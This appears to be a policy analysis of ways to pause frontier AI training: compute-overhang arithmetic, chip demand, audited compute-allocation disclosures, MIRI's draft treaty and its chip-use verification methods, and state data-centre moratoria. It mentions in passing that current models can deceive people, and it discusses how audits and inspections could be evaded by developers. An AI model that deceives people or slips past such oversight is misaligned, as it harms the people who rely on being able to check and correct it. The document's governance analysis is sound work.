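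Even if a law binds every developer it lists, it will cover a smaller share of the relevant companies over time, because new ones can rise as fast as xAI did. Hardware would also become easier to get during a developer-only pause, since chip makers would keep producing and the paused developers would need fewer chips for training. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after two years a newcomer could match a run at the limit with a ninth of the compute. These changes would matter little in a six-week pause, but a two-year pause would have to cover anyone who trains above the limit, including companies founded after the law passed.

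But followers might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If the leaders stopped, the followers would soon have less to copy. They could still catch up, but more slowly than they advance today.

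### The overhang in numbers

The best-known objection to a developer-only pause is that it would leave a compute overhang, which better methods would enlarge. Suppose a law bans training runs larger than today's largest for two years but doesn't restrict hardware. If the stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will be 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as large when the ban ends. If algorithmic progress also makes each unit of compute three times as effective each year, each unit will be 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective by then. Together, these changes would multiply *effective compute*, the computing power a developer using the old methods would have needed to get the same result, by 6.25 × 9, or about 56.

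Suppose a run at the limit before the pause took 90 days on a certain share of the world's chips. After the pause, the same share of chips could do the same number of calculations in about 14 days. With the better methods, a developer could match the old model in less than two days. If the developer trained for the full 90 days, it would have 56 times the effective compute of the old run.

The total would be much lower if hardware grew more slowly. A pause on training might reduce demand for chips and cut the growth of the stock to 1.5 times a year. Hardware would then contribute a factor of 2.25, and the total would be about 20. If hardware did not grow at all, only the factor of 9 from better methods would remain.

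Both growth rates are uncertain. For hardware, Epoch AI's projection to the end of 2028 implies growth by a factor of about 2.15 a year rather than 2.5.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Epoch AI researchers examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, or from a factor of about 5.3 down to 1.8 a year. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the factor was about 4 a year. It may be higher now, since he wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He is well placed to know because he runs one of the companies concerned, but his essay also depends on the claim.

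The table gives the illustrative increase in effective compute after a two-year pause.

| Growth of the chip stock | Methods improve 1.8 times a year | 3 times a year | 5.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hardware frozen) | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| 1.5 times a year | 7 | 20 | 63 |
| 2.15 times a year | 15 | 42 | 130 |
| 2.5 times a year | 20 | 56 | 176 |

Uncertainty about methods affects the size of the jump more than uncertainty about chips. The jump would be bigger if hardware were frozen and methods improved at the highest rate than if hardware grew freely and methods improved at the lowest rate. In the middle column, too, better methods contribute more than new chips (9 against 6.25). A ban on making chips would leave the contribution from methods in place unless the chip shortage also slowed research.

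Rules for developers can affect algorithmic progress. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would restrict the use of new models in AI research, which he thinks has sped up progress since the summer. If the wait slowed algorithmic progress from 5.3 times a year to 3, it would cut the jump from 176-fold to 56-fold. That is a larger cut than a freeze on hardware growth would achieve in the last column, where hardware would otherwise have grown 1.5 times a year. Nobody has shown that a wait of 60 to 90 days would have so large an effect, but the possibility means that a hardware rule could not replace the rules for developers.

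Under a fixed limit in FLOP, better methods would still bring some improvement during the pause. If they tripled effective compute each year, a run just below the limit after two years would have nine times the effective compute of a run that size at the start. To hold capabilities level, the government would have to cut the limit each year to a third of the previous year's.

A factor of 56 in training compute may produce only a few steps up in capability because, as ChinaTalk points out, each step takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took. Developers would also have to share the new chips with inference customers. If those customers used half of the chips that would otherwise go to training, the factor would fall to 28.

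The overhang also does not make powerful AI arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. At the same growth rates, two years of unrestricted development would have raised effective compute by the same factor of about 56, but gradually. The pause holds models back for two years, and developers then recover much of the lost ground within months. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on what researchers would do with the two years and on what they would have learned from the models that developers never built.

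Amodei makes a good case that extra time for research is worth more now than it was in 2023. He compares studying alignment in 2023 models to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failings directly, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But a model trained with 56 times the effective compute may fail in ways that no existing model does. After a long pause, researchers could meet all of those new failings in the same year, including some they would otherwise have met first in weaker models.

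A government could soften the jump by raising the limit in stages. If it let effective compute double every three months, developers would need almost a year and a half to work through a 56-fold increase, and researchers would see several intermediate models. However, the government would have to enforce the limit throughout, while hardware kept growing and more companies became able to break it.

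### Overhangs in other technologies

The overhang argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on arithmetic. If overhangs are common, there should be examples from other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for some in 2023 and found no convincing case. That is a reason to doubt that a pause must end in a sudden jump, but the evidence is limited because history has few cases in which governments held back a product while its main input grew 2.5 times a year.

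The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are a possible counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the five leading naval powers from building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and limited those they built later to 35,000 tons. A further treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. Engines, guns and aircraft kept improving during the halt. In 1937 Japan, which had left the treaty system, began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

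The comparison supports the overhang argument only in part. Several navies had already planned ships far above 35,000 tons before 1922, so the *Yamato* was partly a return to an old trend. Japan took four years to build it, while a developer can train a model in months. The pause also weakened some of the industries that battleships depended on. British firms had so few orders during the treaty years that they closed much of their capacity to make armour plate, and the lost capacity later delayed rearmament.

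Armour plate had few buyers other than navies. If AI chips had few buyers other than the developers of frontier models, a pause on training would shrink the chip industry in the same way, and most of the overhang would be avoided without separate limits on chip makers.

### Whether a pause on training would reduce the demand for chips

Supporters of a developer-only pause can argue that it would slow hardware growth even without any rule for NVIDIA. Companies buy so many AI chips partly because they expect each generation of models to be better and earn more. If the law forbade better models, investors would have less reason to finance new data centres. The illustration allows for this by cutting hardware growth to 1.5 times a year, but chip sales would have to fall a long way for growth to slow that much.

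If installed compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, chip makers add 1.5 units in a year for every unit already installed. If it grows by a factor of 1.5, they add only half a unit, so sales would have to be two thirds below trend. Chip makers would have to cut production by nearly half, not just hold it level.

Training does not account for that much of the demand. If all five leading American developers divide their compute as OpenAI does, their research and training take less than a quarter of the world's total. If a pause removed a full quarter of chip sales and nobody else wanted the chips, the stock would grow about 2.1 times a year instead of 2.5, and the jump after two years would be about 41 instead of 56. A limit on large runs would probably have a smaller effect, because most of OpenAI's research compute goes to experiments that such a limit would allow.

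This calculation may understate the effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's compute, so they probably account for a larger share of new orders than of installed compute. Lenders and shareholders also pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives. If they came to believe that models would stop improving for good, they could withdraw far more money than developers spend on training.

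However, inference would use many of the freed chips. Rodriguez argues that people are "nowhere near making the most of" existing models, and businesses could keep finding uses for them throughout a pause. A developer that is not allowed to train a larger model also has a reason to use its compute to serve customers. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a developer that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute and uses 51% to serve customers. And since makers of AI memory have effectively sold out until the end of 2027, chip companies could lose some orders and still sell everything they can produce.

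Share prices provide a small test of the demand argument. Amodei published his first essay on Saturday, 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind soon endorsed it. On Monday, 14 September, shares in chip makers fell, while those of the hyperscalers rose. The fall suggests that investors expected slower pacing to mean fewer chip orders, as the argument predicts. The rise suggests that they did not expect data centres to stand empty, since developers rent so much of the hyperscalers' capacity. More likely, they expected Microsoft and Amazon to keep their customers and spend less on hardware.

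One trading day can't show how much less. Other news moves share prices too, and Amodei had proposed slower progress, not a halt. Investors may also have doubted that a slowdown would happen, and within three days of the essay President Trump had called the fear of AI a "hoax". Analysts thought that even a pause on training would barely slow growth, which is consistent with large training runs using a small share of compute. Prices after the November essay are even weaker evidence about chips. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7%, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

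The demand argument is therefore right about the direction of the effect but probably overstates its size. A pause on training would reduce orders for chips, but the lost orders alone would slow growth by much less than is needed to bring it down to 1.5 times a year. A collapse in investors' confidence could slow growth that much over several years, but if a government relied on this, the size of the overhang would depend on the stock market.

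### A pause of weeks and a pause of years

At the illustration's middle rates, a six-week pause on training multiplies the effective compute available at the end by about 1.3, which is small compared with the difference between one generation of models and the next. The factor is 2.7 after six months, 7.5 after one year and 56 after two years.

A rule for developers is enough for a pause of weeks. Freezing the chip stock for six weeks would lower the factor only from about 1.26 to 1.13, and a halt at TSMC would take more than six weeks to stop new chips arriving. Few newcomers could reach the frontier that quickly. Inspectors would do more good inside OpenAI and Anthropic than at a chip plant, because the main risk is that a developer continues the same work under another name, such as post-training.

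The case for limiting model developers alone becomes less clear at around six months. The stock of chips would be about 1.6 times as large, which is awkward but manageable if the government raises the limit in stages. If only American developers paused, the pause would by then have lasted about as long as their lead over Chinese developers. Covering every developer capable of a large training run would therefore matter more than slowing NVIDIA down.

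Over a two-year pause, rules for developers would still be necessary, but they would not be enough. If hardware were left unrestricted, the jump at the end of the pause would be about six times as large, and companies outside the pause would have more chips with which to break the limit. Drafters would also have to decide about hardware at the start, because a halt at TSMC takes months to take effect and any delay would add to the stock of chips available to developers when the pause ends.

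## Putting duties on the companies that run data centres

A government can also let the stock of chips grow but control how companies use them. Microsoft could then buy as many NVIDIA chips and build as many data centres as it liked, but it would take on duties as both an operator and a landlord. It is an operator because it runs chips and trains some models of its own on them, and a landlord because it rents chips to OpenAI and other customers, who decide what the chips compute.

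### What Microsoft would have to do

Microsoft would start by telling the government where each group of AI chips above a set size is, how many chips of each type it contains and how much power they can draw. This is the easy part, since Microsoft needs such records anyway and can hardly hide a large site. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed an international register of AI chips among the options for governments, along with compulsory reporting of training compute by cloud companies and developers. They offered these as illustrations, and the 19 co-authors disagreed about which, if any, were desirable.

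Microsoft would also have to identify its large customers. The United States already requires something similar abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued a rule on rented compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that anyone who supplies chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if that data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, and treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a potential violator. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

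The bureau wants to slow China down, not to pause AI development. Its rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether the government will enforce the rule. But the method would suit a pause, because a data-centre company that needs NVIDIA's next generation of chips has a strong reason to check its customers if its supply depends on who they are.

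Microsoft can't tell from a customer's name what the customer is training, but it can estimate roughly how large a run the customer could do. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. With 100,000 H100s for 90 days, a customer could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. If the law banned runs larger than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Microsoft would not need to question this customer. A customer with 200,000 H100s could reach 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, so Microsoft would have to ask what the chips were for, report the answer, and refuse the job if it was a training run above the limit.

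OpenAI rents computing power from several companies, including Oracle and CoreWeave, and each might see only a rental too small to matter. The companies therefore have to report their rentals to one agency that can add them up. The agency also has to keep a running total for each customer, because a developer can spread a training run over a longer rental.

Inspectors matter most where the company running the data centre also trains the models. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, no second company has records to compare with Google's. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarises the duties in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Every data centre with AI chips would have to register, submit to inspections and show that it is very secure against cyberattack. If it trained models,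 it would also have to enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database, and there would have to be a way to prove that it was running the code it claimed to run. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government halt them.

Critics called this a global panopticon. Astral Codex Ten replies that American makers and sellers of medicines such as Xanax already register, admit inspectors and log their sales, and guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few per cent. The comparison is fair for registration and inspection. It is less helpful for the duty to prove what code is running, because an inspector can't see a training run by looking at a rack of chips the way a pharmacist can count pills.

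### Auditing how a developer divides its compute

Dean and Larsen published a method for checking this in November 2026. Each developer would account for all the compute it uses, an outside auditor would check the account, and the developer would then limit the share used to make models more capable. They call the account a *verified compute allocation disclosure*.

The developer would first log every job in a database, with the person or account responsible, the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. The log for a research job would also point to the code, datasets and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. The log for a job that runs a finished model would record which model ran and whether the output feeds into training.

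AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training better models, generating or filtering data, running experiments on algorithms, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. A safety project that also makes models more capable counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen concede that the line is hard to define precisely. They think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with compute meant for other work.

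The developer would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with the method used, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, so that readers could judge whether they were classified correctly. The disclosures would start under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later move to financial reports or a dedicated law, where a false statement would carry real liability.

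Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an imaginary developer.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows add up to 66% before and 20% after, which are Dean and Larsen's figures for capabilities as a whole. The 1% is their 20% total minus the 19% for research. Customers would get more than twice as much compute as before, so this kind of slowdown would make existing AI cheaper or easier to get. Microsoft would also keep its tenant, so landlords would find the proposal easier to accept than a ban on new data centres.

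A rule that only delayed training runs would be simpler, but it would not restrict research, which would produce the larger part of the overhang after a two-year pause. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this part a "software overhang" and adds that China could steal the unused methods before the training runs resumed.

Lifland also argues that almost every milder rule needs these accounts. Under Amodei's waiting period, for example, an auditor would have to check that Anthropic isn't using a new model to build its successor. To do that, the auditor must know what all of Anthropic's internal jobs are doing. The auditor must also confirm that the model isn't doing the same research through a customer's account, and that Anthropic has no chips the auditor doesn't know about.

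Companies that run data centres could help an auditor account for chips it can't see. Amazon and Google know how many chip-hours they sold to Anthropic, so the auditor could compare their invoices with Anthropic's log. This would work best if the law required the companies to answer the auditor's questions. They would be less help with research that a developer mislabels, because an invoice from Amazon wouldn't show whether a job was safety research. Mislabelling is also among the problems that worry Dean and Larsen most.

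### The 15% cap and the one-year delay

For their main estimate, Dean and Larsen assume that developers spend no more than 15% on capabilities from January 2027, which is stricter than their example, in which the developer still spends 20%. They "roughly estimate" that the *intelligence explosion*, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve their own successors, would then come a year later than it otherwise would. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

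A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% reduces a developer's research compute by a factor of 4.4, but its total compute keeps growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that spending roughly quadruples each year at Anthropic and triples at OpenAI. If compute grows as fast as spending, a developer whose total compute quadruples each year regains its former research compute after about 13 months, and one whose total triples does so after about 16 months.

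This calculation assumes that progress depends only on the amount of research compute. A fuller model must also include how much harder each further improvement becomes. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, models the growth rate of software efficiency as research effort divided by a difficulty term, which rises as researchers use up the easier ideas. The post applies this model to a tenfold cut in compute and warns that a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than predicted. The model assumes that a developer can always build on its earlier training, but in practice some advances may require starting from scratch.

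*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the effect of slower compute growth, using OpenAI's spending on compute since 2018 and the company's forecasts up to 2030. In its illustrative scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates may be too late because they predate the rapid progress of 2026, but the four-year delay suggests that slower growth in total compute could matter more than a cut in the share for research. The paper finds longer delays for more demanding milestones.

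Errors in the audit would shorten the one-year delay. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough against a determined cheat, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a developer that reports 15% might be using 21%. In the simple calculation, the delay at Anthropic's rate of growth would then fall from 13 months to 10.

Dean and Larsen write that the year is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and should be used to set up a more durable system, such as Plan A or the international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes. MIRI is an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

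### What happens to the cap when compute doubles

Suppose a developer uses 1 million H100-equivalents, 660,000 of them (66%) for capabilities. A 15% cap cuts the number used for capabilities to 150,000. The table shows how this example changes as the developer's total compute quadruples each year.

| Months after the cap starts | Total compute | Allowed for capabilities at 15% | Share that would hold capabilities at 150,000 |
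|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 150,000 | 15% |
| 6 | 2 million | 300,000 | 7.5% |
| 12 | 4 million | 600,000 | 3.75% |
| 18 | 8 million | 1.2 million | 1.9% |

After each doubling, the cap still keeps research below the 66% of total compute that the developer would prefer to spend on it. But the cap limits only the share, so the amount of research compute doubles whenever the total does. After 18 months the developer has almost twice as much research compute as it had before the cap. A fixed share sets research back by about a year and then lets it grow as fast as before. To keep research compute constant, an agency would have to halve the permitted share every six months.

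The cap also does not prevent a very large training run. At 40% of peak speed, 150,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's run in a little over three months if the developer gave up its other experiments while it ran. After one doubling, the run would take about seven weeks. A pause on frontier training would therefore have to limit the size of runs as well as cap the share.

One way to deal with the doubling is to cap the amount of research compute instead of the share. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute as the first of several restrictions. In the example, the developer could use 150,000 H100-equivalents for research no matter how many more it bought. A fixed cap would also remove an incentive created by the 15% rule, which allows a developer 150,000 more H100-equivalents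 for research for every extra million it rents for its customers.

In August the AI Futures Project suggested requiring developers to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, for example at least 70% to serving customers and 25% to safety work whose code and results they publish. This would leave at most 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company has little reason to advance capabilities in work that its rivals can read. If a developer's total compute doubled, the amount available within the remaining 5% would double too. The government would therefore measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the minimum shares, which could make up for both growth in compute and better methods.

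The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes shifting resources only if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold set in advance. Permitted uses would then include running existing models and developing new applications for them. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but somebody would have to notice in time that the threshold had been crossed, and the compute accounts would already have to exist.

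The effect of any rule about shares of compute also depends on which total a company uses. A 15% cap would allow 240,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities if the total is the 1.6 million that DeepMind used at the end of 2025, but about 600,000 if it is the roughly 4 million that Google had in operation.

The method of adding up different chips can matter just as much. Suppose a developer does its research on 1,000 of NVIDIA's older H200 chips and serves customers with 1,000 newer GB300s. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on Epoch AI's index for running AI agents. By that measure, research takes 11% of the total and the developer complies. The GB300's lead in peak 8-bit operations is much smaller, and if the rule counted each GB300 as 2.5 H200s, research would take 29%, nearly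 twice the permitted share. Dean and Larsen would have each developer publish its conversion ratios so that outsiders can redo the sum, but a law would need to fix one set of ratios for all developers.

### More chips in the meantime

This scope would not limit the hardware part of the overhang, because operators could keep adding chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to Plan A, under which the United States and China would hold back software progress while building up huge amounts of compute. The extra compute could help researchers make AI safer, but it would also make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down.

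If a pause ended as planned, monitoring would help the agency release chips for training in stages, because it would know where they were. If the deal collapsed, the inspectors would leave, but each side would keep its chips and have more hardware for a race than when the deal began. This is a serious objection to a pause of several years but hardly matters for one of six months.

### The stricter version in the MIRI draft

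*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China, which could last for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. It would put much heavier duties on data centres than Dean and Larsen's proposal would, because the two governments would not trust each other.

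Under Article V, owners would have 120 days to register every *covered chip cluster* and bring the chips together in monitored facilities. A covered cluster is a set of chips large enough to need monitoring, and the draft sets that threshold very low, at anything above 16 H100-equivalents. Owners such as Microsoft would keep their chips and could still earn money from permitted work, but they could no longer decide alone where to put them or what to run on them.

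Microsoft's largest sites would probably become monitored facilities. Consolidation would be harder for smaller owners. A university with three standard servers of eight H100s each would be over the limit and would have to move them or split them up. Some smaller owners already keep their chips in large data centres, but the rest would need to find space and power elsewhere within four months, too little time to build a typical data centre. Many small owners might find it easier to switch their chips off.

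Article VII covers *chip-use verification*, which means checking what a set of chips is doing. It provides for on-site inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of work an operator has declared. If the inspectors can't verify what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off. Scher and colleagues would first establish whether chips are running existing models or training new ones.

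The cameras would show whether anyone moved chips or changed the cables between them. Power readings would show how hard the chips were working, so an operator couldn't declare a hall idle while it drew nearly its full load. Network traffic is better evidence of the kind of work being done. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange results, whereas a model that serves customers usually runs on many small groups of chips, and little data passes between the groups. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which looks like ordinary use.

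Repeat runs can settle some of these doubts. The operator keeps the code, the data and regular snapshots of each job. The inspectors pick short segments at random, run them again on chips they trust, and compare the results. They need to repeat only a small part of the work. If they check 1% of the segments and an operator has falsified 300, the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But they can repeat only the work the operator has declared, so they still need the power and network readings to detect anything else.

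Under Article VII's rule on switching off, the operator loses the use of its chips until it can show what they are doing. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the developer keeps using compute that the auditor can't account for, and that compute becomes part of a published error rate. Article VII protects the pause better, but a failed sensor or a customer's refusal to reveal its code could halt legitimate work. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would be costly for industry.

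### Which checks exist today

The UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute as verifiable today or in the near future. The amount is much easier to verify, because anyone with access to a building can count its chips. To learn how a developer divides its compute, an auditor needs accurate logs or technical checks that work without them.

| Check | What it can establish | State at the end of 2026 |
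|---|---|---|
| Register of sites and chips | Who has how many chips | Feasible now |
| Customer checks | Who rents the chips | Required at some data centres outside the United States |
| Power readings and satellite images | Whether a site is running | Feasible now |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether anyone moves or rewires chips | Feasible now, at some cost to secrecy |
| Audited compute accounts | How a cooperative developer divides its compute | Could start now |
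| The same accounts against a determined cheat | How any developer divides its compute | Needs further measures and testing |
| Network measurements and repeat runs | Whether declared work matches actual work | Needs development for frontier data centres |
| Tamper-resistant controls on the chip | What a chip is doing, with fewer inspections | Needs development |

Most checks that work without trust still need development. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) stresses that he isn't an expert, but concludes that if governments signed a treaty to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

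This also explains how Scher and colleagues can call their agreement technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Inspectors need no new technology to confirm that a rack has no power. How much ordinary AI use can continue under a strict pause depends on tools that don't exist yet, so a government that may want such a pause later has a reason to pay for their development now. For a pause within the United States, audited accounts and legal penalties might be enough in the meantime, because the government can send investigators into Microsoft or OpenAI and prosecute anyone who lies to them.

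## Stopping the construction of new data centres

The duties described so far would let Microsoft keep building data centres. A *construction moratorium* instead stops companies from building new ones, without restricting the work inside existing ones.

A moratorium on new data centres often binds the bodies that approve them, rather than directly binding companies such as Microsoft. A large data centre usually needs planning permission from a town or county, environmental permits from the state and a connection from the grid operator, and a moratorium can require any of these bodies to stop granting them. Compliance is easy to check because the officials know what they have approved.

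Much of the AI industry's work would continue under a ban on new data centres. OpenAI could keep training on the chips it already rents, researchers could keep improving algorithms, and TSMC could keep packaging NVIDIA's chips. Microsoft could install those chips in another country, or in another state if the ban was local. A data centre also takes one to two years to build, so a ban on new projects would have little effect on the supply of compute in its first year, and a 12-month ban may end before the first site it blocked would have opened.

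### Sanders's national moratorium

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants a moratorium across the United States. In February 2026 he welcomed a moratorium in Denver and agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs, but added in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that these were not the only concerns. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would bring "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

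The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts (MW) that has either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each. A rack of NVIDIA's recent chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so the second definition would include a modern AI data centre of that size even if its owner claimed it was for something else.

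No "construction or upgrading" could start or continue at these sites. Work on half-finished data centres would have to stop on the day the law took effect, so the bill would affect the supply of compute much sooner than a ban on new permits would. The bill doesn't define upgrading. The term presumably includes replacing old chips with faster ones, but a court might have to decide whether Microsoft may replace a broken server with a newer model.

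The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that required the government to approve AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and protected communities from higher electricity bills and environmental harm. Legislators could argue about the distribution of wealth for a decade, so these terms suit someone who wants leverage over Congress better than someone who wants a year for safety research. The Energy Department could inspect sites and demand records, but the bill sets no fine for a company that builds anyway.

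To stop American companies from moving the chips abroad, the bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws today. If companies could neither install new chips in the United States nor export them, NVIDIA would lose most of its market. The bill would then nearly halt hardware growth, although it would not limit chip production. Its effect would depend on whether American export law could cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to countries such as Malaysia.

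When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March, the Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber (Associated Press, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, published by PBS). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

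### New York, Maine and Texas

New York was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium. Under Executive Order 62, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July 2026, the state's environmental department stopped issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

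The pause also covers permits for expanding existing sites, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains. Builders can still get permits if the department had already judged their applications complete, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* The order also exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education.

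New York's legislature had passed a bill with a lower limit of 20 MW and a fixed term of one year. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* reports that the bill would have exempted projects already under construction. The sponsor cited power demand, water use and residents' utility bills, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. By May, projects totalling nearly 12,000 MW were waiting to connect to the state's grid, and more than 8,000 MW of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

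Maine almost became the first state to pause the construction of large data centres. In April its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped towns and state agencies from approving data centres of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027 (W.Media, *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development*, 2026). According to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, from the Office of the Maine Governor, Governor Janet Mills supported a moratorium because of what massive data centres had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states, but she vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a $550 million data centre at a closed mill in the town of Jay. That project was expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The House then voted 72 to 65 on the bill, short of the two thirds needed to override the veto (Budion,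 *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*, 2026).

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. No project may move forward until the grid operator (ERCOT) and the utility regulator have finished the audit. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) gives no minimum size for the data centres covered and no end date for the audit. ERCOT had connection requests for more than 474,000 MW, over five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centres. Developers often apply in several places for one project, so they will probably never build most of the capacity requested.

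E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* reported that it was not yet clear how long the audit would take. Opponents of the industry told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the directive fell short of a true moratorium, and the state's agriculture commissioner called it "all hat and no cattle".

| Measure | Whom it binds | Size limit | Duration | Exemptions | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
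| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | Builders and operators across the United States, and hardware exporters | AI "at scale", or above 20 MW with high-power or liquid-cooled racks | Until Congress passes the required laws and ends it | None | AI safety, jobs, electricity bills, environment |
| New York's order | State environmental department | 50 MW | Until the study is finished, perhaps a year | Complete applications; sites mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education, among others | Grid, water, air, communities |
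| New York's bill | State environmental department | 20 MW | One year | Projects under construction, among others | Power, water, utility bills |
| Maine's vetoed bill | Towns and state agencies | 20 MW | Until 1 November 2027 | None for the Jay project, hence the veto | Time to study the industry's effects |
| Texas directive | Grid operator and utility regulator | None stated | Until the audit is finished | None stated | Grid reliability, water, local costs |

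More states may follow. Oregon's governor has asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, and a Virginia senator has proposed a three-year moratorium, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. In New Mexico, legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, and the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause large new projects on her first day, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

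### How power and water shaped these limits

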